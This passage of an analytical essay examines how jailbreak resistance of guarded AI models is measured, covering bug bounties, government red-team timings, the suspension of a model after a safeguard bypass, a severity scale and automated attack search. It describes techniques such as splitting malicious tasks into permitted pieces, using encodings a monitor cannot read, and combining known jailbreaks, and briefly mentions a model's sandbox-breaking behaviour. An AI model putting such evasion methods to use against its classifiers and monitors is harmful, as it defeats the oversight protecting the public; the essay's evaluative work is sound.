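Cunningham and colleagues also describe success slightly differently across the defences. For the last generation, they count a jailbreak as universal if it answered all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and they report that nothing passed the same test on the production system. For the cascade, they write that no jailbreak answered all the questions in detail "similar to" an unguarded model's, which was a separate and stricter standard in the original HackerOne programme. If the phrase means the same here, one of the cascade's five high-risk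 findings could have answered all eight questions at half detail, which would have counted as universal in the earlier round. The researchers may well have meant the half-detail threshold throughout, since their abstract uses a similarly loose phrase about the production system.

They also define a universal jailbreak more loosely than they test for one, as a method that works on "a majority of target queries". Sharma and colleagues' definition required the vast majority. By the looser definition, every high-risk finding in the table would be universal, including the one against the production system, which answered six or seven of the eight questions. As in the HackerOne programme, the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on requiring answers to every question.

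The last question can be an obstacle. In the February 2025 demo, participants who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours of active work to answer the eighth, according to Anthropic, and two people who had answered seven never finished. A method that answers seven questions might therefore need only a few more hours of work to become a universal jailbreak, or it might never become one.

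Outsiders can't settle these ambiguities by asking participants. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lets participants say they took part, but requires them to get permission before disclosing the questions, classifier details or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. The programme now covers only biological questions, so its future results won't be directly comparable with those for the four systems.

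### The universal jailbreaks that the bounty missed

Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to the cascade and, according to Cunningham and colleagues, found no universal jailbreak. In a footnote, the researchers disclose that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, but needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the number of experts, hours or jailbreaks, so readers can't compare the two results on the same scale.

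They don't name the experts either, though they thank the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of the system. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the help government testers received when they attacked its classifiers. They could see classifier scores, practise on unguarded models and read internal documentation about the safeguards and their known weaknesses. At critical times they were in daily contact with Anthropic's staff. If the experts who broke the cascade had similar help, some of their success came from information a criminal would lack.

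Even so, their success shows that a large bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. When a bounty ends without one, we learn that participants did not find one with the time, tools and incentives they had. That helps us judge how hard the system is to break, but it can't prove that the system has no universal jailbreak.

This weakens the result for the production system in particular, because participants sent it only about a third as many queries as they sent the cascade, and Cunningham and colleagues report no separate expert result for it. Anthropic tells general readers that no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak, and does not mention the footnote. The footnote doesn't contradict that statement, which is about the production system, but readers would probably find it less reassuring if they knew that a larger bounty had missed universal jailbreaks in the previous system.

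The footnote matters less for the comparison between systems. A design that slows down bounty participants probably slows down experts too, so the ranking of the four systems could be right even if all of them can be broken. Testing this would require expert results for each system, which Anthropic has not published.

How much the missed jailbreaks matter also depends on who might find them. According to the Anthropic safeguards report, someone planning an attack is unlikely to find a highly effective universal jailbreak alone and keep using it for long. The attacker would have to find it well before bounty participants, other red-teamers or people who post jailbreaks online, because Anthropic could fix the weakness after learning of it. The cascade result suggests that bounty participants alone may not find such jailbreaks soon enough, and that the argument also depends heavily on expert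 testers.

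## Timed tests by government experts

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. Its red team poses as attackers, usually with the developer's cooperation, and records how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the team had by then found one in every system it had tested. Because the team always succeeded, the time it needed is the most informative part of each result.

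### What the institute times

The testers look for one method that gets a model to comply with a high share of the harmful requests its developer trained it to refuse. In some comparisons, AISI also requires the answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This rules out jailbreaks that work only by making the model much less competent.

AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tests secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders don't know how many requests a jailbreak method had to get the model to answer. The institute also doesn't explain how it counts time when several people work together or a program does part of the work. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star republished in 2026, describes a case of both. Four of the institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to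 give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced the instructions.

Four people working together for six hours do 24 person-hours of work, and an algorithm that runs overnight may add nothing to the experts' time. Uncertainty about how the hours were counted hardly matters when comparing 10 minutes with seven hours, but it makes a difference between six and seven hours meaningless.

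### The 40-fold rise

In AISI's best-known comparison, one model took 10 minutes to jailbreak and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Both tests used requests for help with biological misuse. Testers broke the first model with a known attack but needed a new one for the second. AISI describes the increase in time as a roughly 40-fold rise in expert effort. It doesn't name the models or say whether they came from the same developer.

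The two times describe different kinds of work. Suppose a tester spends a few minutes trying known attacks and invents new ones only if those all fail. If a developer has blocked every known attack except one, the tester will still break the model in about 10 minutes. Blocking the last one raises the time to several hours, even if the fix was small. The 40-fold difference therefore doesn't mean that the second model's safeguards were 40 times as strong overall.

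Blocking known attacks is still valuable because people with little skill depend on them. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar jailbreak. But if somebody published the new jailbreak before the developer blocked it, the next attacker might again need only a few minutes.

### Differences between subjects, developers and kinds of access

The institute's other timings vary almost as much as the two in its main comparison. Davies, who leads the red team, gave approximate figures for two of these differences, shown here beside the 40-fold rise.

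| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours | 40 |
| Subject of the requests, on the same model (other harms against biological misuse) | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Developer, among recent models (biological misuse) | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The gap between subjects is the best evidence that dedicated safeguards help. The same team attacked the same model, so neither the testers' skill nor the model's general ability can easily explain the gap. AISI notes that some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, may cover only one subject. It also suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to defend, because a developer can block more requests without refusing ordinary users.

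This helps explain why a model can seem both very secure and very easy to break. An OpenAI spokesperson told the trade publication SC Media that GPT-5 had gone through about 5,000 hours of red-teaming before its release in August 2025. Yet SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* describes at least three groups that claimed to have broken the model within a day and obtained instructions for explosive devices. Two of them needed only three or four messages. Those requests were for things like petrol bombs, so the results are weak evidence of how well GPT-5 was guarded against biological misuse. Protection can be uneven even within biology. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

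The differences between developers make the 40-fold rise harder to interpret. If the first model came from a developer with weak safeguards and the second from one with strong safeguards, much of the rise could be due to the gap between the companies. A tenfold gap, for example, would leave only a fourfold improvement over the six months. AISI cautions that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and subjects are measured.

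Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much harder to defend. An attacker can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any classifiers, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. AISI found that experts broke these models very quickly, in about the same time as poorly defended closed models. A closed model's seven-hour time depends on the developer keeping control of the model and the systems around it.

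### Why more capable models are not much harder to break

The institute's data give little support to the idea that smarter models would recognise what an attacker was doing and refuse to help, as some people expected when Davies started working on jailbreaks. The institute and Gray Swan AI, a security company, held a public competition in which people attacked many models. The institute then compared the average success rate of selected attacks on each model with that model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

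The relationship was weak. In a linear fit, scores on the science test accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The correlation was about 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match. Davies describes a slight tendency for more capable models to do better, but one far too small to explain a 40-fold rise.

The competition measured how often selected attacks succeeded, not how long experts took to find universal jailbreaks. Developers of the most capable models may spend more on safeguards, so even the small correlation could be partly due to that spending. Still, the result fits the 30-fold gap within a single model, which capability can't explain.

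Better capabilities can help an attacker. If a model can process a language or encoding that the monitoring model can't, the attacker and the model can exchange messages that the monitor can't read. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into building and testing them.

### Results for models released in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) says that the institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert red-teaming. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. News reports in May 2026 gave a matching figure of about six hours for breaking OpenAI's newest chatbot, though The Star doesn't give the model's version number.

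The six hours in this test can't be compared directly with the seven in the institute's earlier comparison, which covered biological misuse. This test covered hacking, which is harder to guard against because security professionals need much of the same help as criminals. Davies's team had needed only 10 minutes for requests outside biology on one earlier model. If those requests included hacking, six hours would be a large improvement, but the talk doesn't list them.

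OpenAI's own measurements for GPT-5.6, released in July, also suggest that hacking is harder to guard against than biological misuse. On sets of deliberately difficult examples, the company's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the biological ones and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. It therefore missed a share of the cybersecurity examples nearly four times as large, although that set may have been more difficult.

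The institute reported finding universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours, even though OpenAI repaired weaknesses along the way. Some of the jailbreaks worked on long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. OpenAI doesn't say which of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, the institute attacked in each round.

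We can learn more from these repeated successes than from a single recorded time. If there had been only a few universal jailbreaks, each repair should have made the next one noticeably harder to find. OpenAI doesn't give times for each round, so outsiders can't tell whether later jailbreaks took longer to find. OpenAI worked on blocking the jailbreaks it received, but the institute expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

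The published times may also not apply to the versions customers use. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. That version may have been much harder to break, or an expert may only have needed to adapt the old method.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results for OpenAI's model, released in September, from a different group of testers, four private organisations. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock help that OpenAI's policies block while leaving the model able to do the work. The testers were told which stage of the safeguards had stopped them. But OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced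 help with developing exploits. OpenAI then added defences against them.

The safeguards section of the GPT-6 Astra card includes no jailbreak test by the British institute. The private organisations' result therefore can't be added to the institute's series of jailbreak times, and it doesn't show that the institute's team would also have failed.

Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't always improve from one model to the next. OpenAI reported "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, and said it had responded by adjusting what the models refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), notes that the adjustment only partly made up for the regressions.

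Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network in five hours on its fastest run. The institute was measuring the model's hacking ability, so this is not a newer jailbreak time. The version it tested lacked the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks. The red-team posts on the AISI research blog up to late November 2026 include no newer timing of human experts.

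The Star lists Anthropic's Claude among the systems in which the institute has found major safety gaps, but does not report how long it took to find them. Experts outside the bounty broke the two-stage cascade that guarded Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic has not published how many hours they needed. The next section covers Claude Fable 5, whose release involved both the British and American governments.

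The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has also tested guarded models, with a much smaller budget than its British counterpart. Its best-documented result with OpenAI concerns agent hijacking. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's team found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent. The team at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless, but then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. This was not a jailbreak, so its success rate can't be compared with the British times.

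### Why a few experts need hours and a crowd needs thousands

Much of the gap arises because the crowd's total includes the hours of everyone who failed. It is fairer to compare the institute's seven hours with the roughly 27 to 100 hours that successful bounty participants reported, depending on the round. Those figures are still about four to 14 times as high, and some of the remaining difference must come from the systems and the requests.

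Experience probably explains much of the red-teamers' speed. OpenAI says that those who return for several launches learn how its safeguards work and build up their methods. The reported time doesn't include this preparation. Suppose a team spends 2,000 hours a year developing methods and uses them to test ten models. Each six-hour success would then depend on 200 hours of earlier work. An attacker who had to develop the same methods alone would need much more than six hours, but a group that attacked models regularly could also spread that work across many models.

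Team members can also share what they learn, so they don't repeat each other's failed ideas. Bounty participants who work under confidentiality rules may each spend hours finding that the same idea doesn't work. Specialised tools save more time, because a program can try thousands of variations while the experts plan their next step.

Access also makes a large difference. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the institute the exact wording of its policies, the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each exchange. An ordinary attacker might see only that a reply had stopped. With this information, a tester can tell which safeguard blocked an attempt and why, change one thing, and see whether the label changes. Authorised testers presumably don't risk account bans either.

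This access makes it hard to estimate from the test times how long criminals would need. An attack that took six hours with inside information might take several days without it, or several months. Nobody has published a test in which equally skilled teams attacked the same model with and without the extra access, so there is no reliable way to adjust the times.

Deadlines could become a problem as safeguards improve. If a jailbreak would take three months but a team has only three weeks to test a model before its release, the team can report only that it didn't succeed in that time. This hadn't affected the institute's figures by the end of 2025, because its team had broken every system it tested. If a search failed, the institute could report only a lower bound on the time needed instead of an exact figure.

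### Whether the defences improved or the tests changed

The longer times probably reflect real improvements in safeguards, at least for biological misuse. AISI attributes them to new forms of safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and faster fixes for the jailbreaks that testers find. This explanation is supported by the team needing hours in subjects where developers had built dedicated defences, compared with minutes in other subjects on the same model.

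The testers may have become more skilled, which would hide some of the improvement in the safeguards. Davies says the team has responded to each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks. If the testers became twice as fast between the two models in the 40-fold comparison, the original team would have needed about 14 hours for the second model, an 80-fold rise. More access to the safeguards would also have hidden some of the improvement. Less access, or a longer list of requests to answer, would have made the test take longer for reasons unrelated to the model. AISI also says it sometimes tests systems before release, or with safeguards that differ from the public version's.

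OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how the choice of attacks can exaggerate progress. The model refused 98.2% of a fixed set of hostile prompts about severe biological risks, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the cybersecurity prompts, refusals rose from 59.0% to 91.5%. But the attacking programs had written these prompts to break earlier models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. OpenAI reduced a different source of bias by taking half the prompts from an attacking program that it hadn't used to train GPT-6 Astra. The new model also did better against attackers that could adapt over several turns of conversation. These tests covered the model without the classifiers around it.

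SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests it blocked also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. AISI's report doesn't give refusal rates alongside the times its experts took, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours came from blocking more legitimate biology questions.

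The institute could separate these explanations by having one team attack an old model and a new one with the same requests, the same access and no previously used attacks. Both times would then measure how long it takes to invent a jailbreak, which the original 10 minutes did not. Several teams would have to repeat the test, because one lucky idea could easily cut the time from seven hours to two.

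## What happened after Claude Fable 5 was released

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after the US government learned of a way around its safeguards. The model came back on 1 July. The episode lets us compare what testers found before launch with what outsiders found afterwards.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but different safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. If the cybersecurity safeguards failed completely, anyone with an account could use Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

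### The testing claims of 9 June

At launch, Anthropic announced that testers in an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It also disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period. Three days later, Anthropic said that all red-teaming, including work by its own teams and the US government, had totalled thousands of hours.

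Most of the 1,000 hours were spent attacking Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the public part of the bounty used Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, with the same classifier but a different probe. Anthropic estimated the hours from the number of attempts, and the card gives the total as "on the order of 1,000 hours", which is looser than "over 1,000". A private bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions. If each took as long as an attempt in the public bounty, they would total about 20 hours, though a submission may well have taken longer.

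| Testers | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | At least ten days | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
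| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Not stated | No tasks completed |

If each expert test had one tester, the external work with a published duration adds up to perhaps 1,200 hours. Much of the rest of the "thousands of hours" must have come from groups whose hours Anthropic has not published.

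Participants in the bounty also had no programming interface for running automated attacks, and they couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifiers blocked them. A real attacker could have both advantages. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back, completed 5% of a set of short, mostly simple hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. That difference is good evidence that the new safeguards worked much better than the old ones, at least against this attacker.

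Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", a much more modest prediction than the headline figure. The expert results fit this prediction fairly well. The institute's team had a jailbreak for single questions within hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but it could not reliably get the model to finish a long one. Trajectory Labs needed five days just to adapt its Firefox method, which it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards.

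The institute warned against using the times it took to jailbreak models to compare how robust they are. Its testers had a shortened testing period and had to adapt their methods to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. So we can't conclude that Fable 5 was harder or easier to break than GPT-5.5, which the institute broke in six hours.

The public bounty produced two narrow jailbreaks, about one per 500 hours, and no universal one. The narrow jailbreaks were probably the better guide to what would follow. In Anthropic's public demo of February 2025, the people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in a week. At the bounty's rate, that much effort would produce about seven narrow jailbreaks. This estimate is crude, because the public would choose its own tasks and have different skills, but a careful reader of the system card should still have expected somebody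 to announce a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 within days.

### The first public claims

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed a prompt-based jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. By 12 June, Anthropic had reviewed several such disclosures and concluded that the model's answers were either harmless or gave no help that depended on Mythos-level abilities.

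Claims like these are unusually hard to judge from a screenshot. Opus 4.8 takes over when the classifiers flag a request, so a worrying answer in a Fable 5 session may have come from the older model. Users see a notice when this happens, but a screenshot can easily leave it out.

Outside opinion was divided on how easy Fable 5 would be to jailbreak. In Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*, Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, predicted that a few polite requests with an innocent cover story would be enough to get an exploit for a hospital network. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who had built a framework for testing AI models on offensive work, reported that Fable 5 handed every turn to Opus 4.8 on real, multi-step exploitation tasks. O'Reilly's result is better evidence than Guillemet's prediction, which was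 based on the record of earlier models. It also agrees with a pre-release test in which Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message requests about hacking, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, published on 16 June 2026, covers hundreds of thousands of automated attempts across ten categories of harm. Both models resisted most of them, but attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded in some cases. The ten categories go well beyond the subjects that Fable 5's new classifiers cover, so these successes don't show that the cybersecurity safeguards failed. FAR.AI also tested Fable 5 for its leaderboard.

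### The export-control directive

The suspension resulted from a finding by researchers at Amazon, whose prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody.

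The government's letter gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic, which by then had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The case for acting quickly depends on the abilities the safeguards were blocking. In one of Anthropic's tests, which left out some of the Firefox browser's usual defences, Mythos 5 turned known crashes into working exploits in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. An official who learns that someone has got past the classifiers can't immediately tell whether the method is narrow or could be extended to far more dangerous work. If it can be extended, every day of delay gives attackers access to those abilities. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. This suggests that officials were worried about the underlying model as well as the bypass.

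Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its later retests support the second point. They found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

These retests show that the outputs in the report were not dangerous, but not whether the technique could produce dangerous ones. Amazon's researchers may have found easy vulnerabilities because the code they chose contained easy ones. To find out, Anthropic would have to try the same technique on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find. Its redeployment post states that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but reports no such test. The technique's limits matter because the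 classifiers must separate routine bug searches from exceptionally difficult ones, and the two may be hard to tell apart before the model has found anything.

Anthropic also objected that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, as the order implied, no leading developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses. This argument is persuasive against a rule covering all models, but less so against a stricter rule for the few models whose abilities without safeguards are far ahead of what the public already has, and Anthropic had itself judged Mythos 5 too risky for general release. The order was still a poor fit for the problem, because a jailbreak works equally well whether or not the user is American.

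### What changed before the model came back

On 26 June, the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

The main technical change was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure applies only to an attack Anthropic already knew about. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When the model returned, users therefore got more refusals in exchange for protection against a technique whose known results Anthropic considered harmless.

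Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, a single failure was enough to prompt the order despite good overall test results.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests that the government has the power to license releases, but Anthropic describes its commitments as voluntary and wants any such power set out in law. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after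 a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

### A scale for how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how much one jailbreak mattered, and there was no accepted scale to measure this. After the model's return, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Each jailbreak is scored on four axes.

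| Axis | What scores high | What scores low or zero |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | Output that attackers can already get from widely available tools |
| Breadth | One technique that works on many targets and tasks | A technique that works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Works within a try or two and needs little skill with AI models | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
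| Discoverability | Already public, or very easy to find | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

The number of hours it takes to find a jailbreak is relevant only to the last axis. Two jailbreaks could each take 30 hours to find, and one might reveal a bug that any scanner would catch while the other makes the model write exploits on demand. The bounty campaigns' measures of effort would be identical for both. Discovery time also doesn't measure how much work each later attack takes, which falls under ease of weaponization.

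Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had made a model find Log4Shell before anybody else could. Today the same jailbreak would score CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding would be CJS-0, the lowest possible rating, if we accept Anthropic's retests. Anthropic drafted the scale, and this finding was the reason its product was suspended, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to do the scoring. The scale could still be right, and the Log4Shell example shows why some comparison with existing tools makes sense.

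Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools can also understate the harm when several models are vulnerable. If five companies release equally capable models, and each has a jailbreak that unlocks the same dangerous ability, each company could argue that its own jailbreak adds nothing to the other four. All five might then score zero, even though attackers would be much better off than if none of the models could be broken.

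The discretion to raise a score matters more in cybersecurity than in biology, where a novice needs help with many steps. A hacker may need only one new flaw in widely used software. Anthropic cites this as a reason to raise a score even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

A powerful jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while one trustworthy researcher keeps it secret, but it gets the maximum score as soon as the researcher posts it online. A low rating for a secret jailbreak is therefore partly a judgement about whether it will stay secret.

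Alongside the scale, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme is useful for finding weaknesses to repair, but even a full list of submissions wouldn't show how much effort went into finding them, because people who try and fail have no reason to report it.

### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. The main claim in its *System Card* (2026) is that the company has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and still has found none for Fable 5. In June, the claim was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

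Anthropic's new claim is weaker. The card's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a lot of extra help. A universal jailbreak that took experts weeks to find, or that its finder kept secret, would not fit that description. Someone could therefore privately hold such a jailbreak for Fable 5 without contradicting the claim, and outsiders could not check the claim until that person showed somebody the jailbreak.

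The outcome of the institute's partial jailbreak is also unclear. When Fable 5 launched, the institute's testers were still modifying the attack to work on long tasks. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but the cybersecurity safeguards section of the September card doesn't cover how the institute's work ended.

For Fable 5.1, that section reports less human effort than the June card did, and no new public bounty. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into pieces that were each allowed. Six of those ten produced no working exploit, and four produced one only with the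 help of a second, less capable model.

Whether those four count as failures depends on how much Fable 5.1 contributed. Anthropic expects less capable models would have done about as well without it. Anthropic tested this for the Amazon report, but here the card includes only the expectation. Testing it would mean giving the weaker model the same tasks and the same amount of human help, without Fable 5.1, and seeing whether it still produces four exploits. If it doesn't, the testers had found a real way to extract help from the guarded model, even though each request looked harmless.

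The other outside results were more favourable. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, which had hosted the June bounty, got useful information on two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. On Anthropic's internal test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

However, the safeguards were no longer supposed to block the same things. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. Gray Swan's attacker also got the model to write inputs that demonstrate some known vulnerabilities, which the new policy permits. Most of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 in June would therefore probably not have counted as a jailbreak in September. Anthropic had concluded that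 defenders gain more than attackers from this kind of work, and the change reduced refusals of legitimate requests. Jailbreak counts for the two versions therefore measure success against different rules.

### Fable 5.2

Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with the new version than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic describes the new version's safeguards as equally robust.

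That would be a substantial improvement if true, but Help Net Security gives no red-teaming hours or jailbreak counts to support it. The AI Security Institute and two other organisations tested the underlying model before release, but testing the model without its safeguards doesn't measure how hard they are to break. The fall in blocks could be due to more accurate classifiers, more permissive rules, or both.

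## Automated search compared with human effort

The campaigns and expert tests described so far relied mainly on people. Automated attack search uses a program or an AI model to generate and test jailbreak attempts, with little or no human help. Each attempt costs far less than a person's time. But it is hard to tell how much human work a program could replace, because people and programs rarely attack the same safeguards under the same conditions. The AI Security Leaderboard, which FAR.AI published in July 2026, comes closest to a direct comparison.

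### How the leaderboard search worked

Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques combine in more than 100 million ways. On each model, the researchers tried 1,000 combinations that a program drew at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer chose.

Testing every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so the researchers ran three rounds. They first tested each combination on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Combinations that succeeded on at least half of a domain's requests moved on to 24 new ones from that domain, and those that succeeded on at least half again moved on to the domain's full set of 72. A combination counted as universal if it reached the 75% threshold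 on the full set in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

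The dollar figures depend heavily on how they are calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, gives $24 for a universal cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5, a simple average of spending per jailbreak found. For the same model and domain, the full report also gives a stricter estimate of $206, which discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably.

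The $14,200 is a lower bound only for an attacker who searches the way FAR.AI did. The full report gives the same bound for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the search also found nothing. The bound therefore seems to depend more on how far FAR.AI searched than on how strong any one safeguard is, and it is not evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally robust.

### What the red-teamer added

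The raw counts understate the red-teamer's advantage because the random search had twice as many tries. On Grok 4.5, the red-teamer found 385 universal combinations and the random search found 63, so the red-teamer's combinations were 12 times as likely to be universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, they were 26 times as likely. The red-teamer achieved this despite having to spread the 500 choices evenly over 23 basic strategies, and without tailoring them to any particular model or domain.

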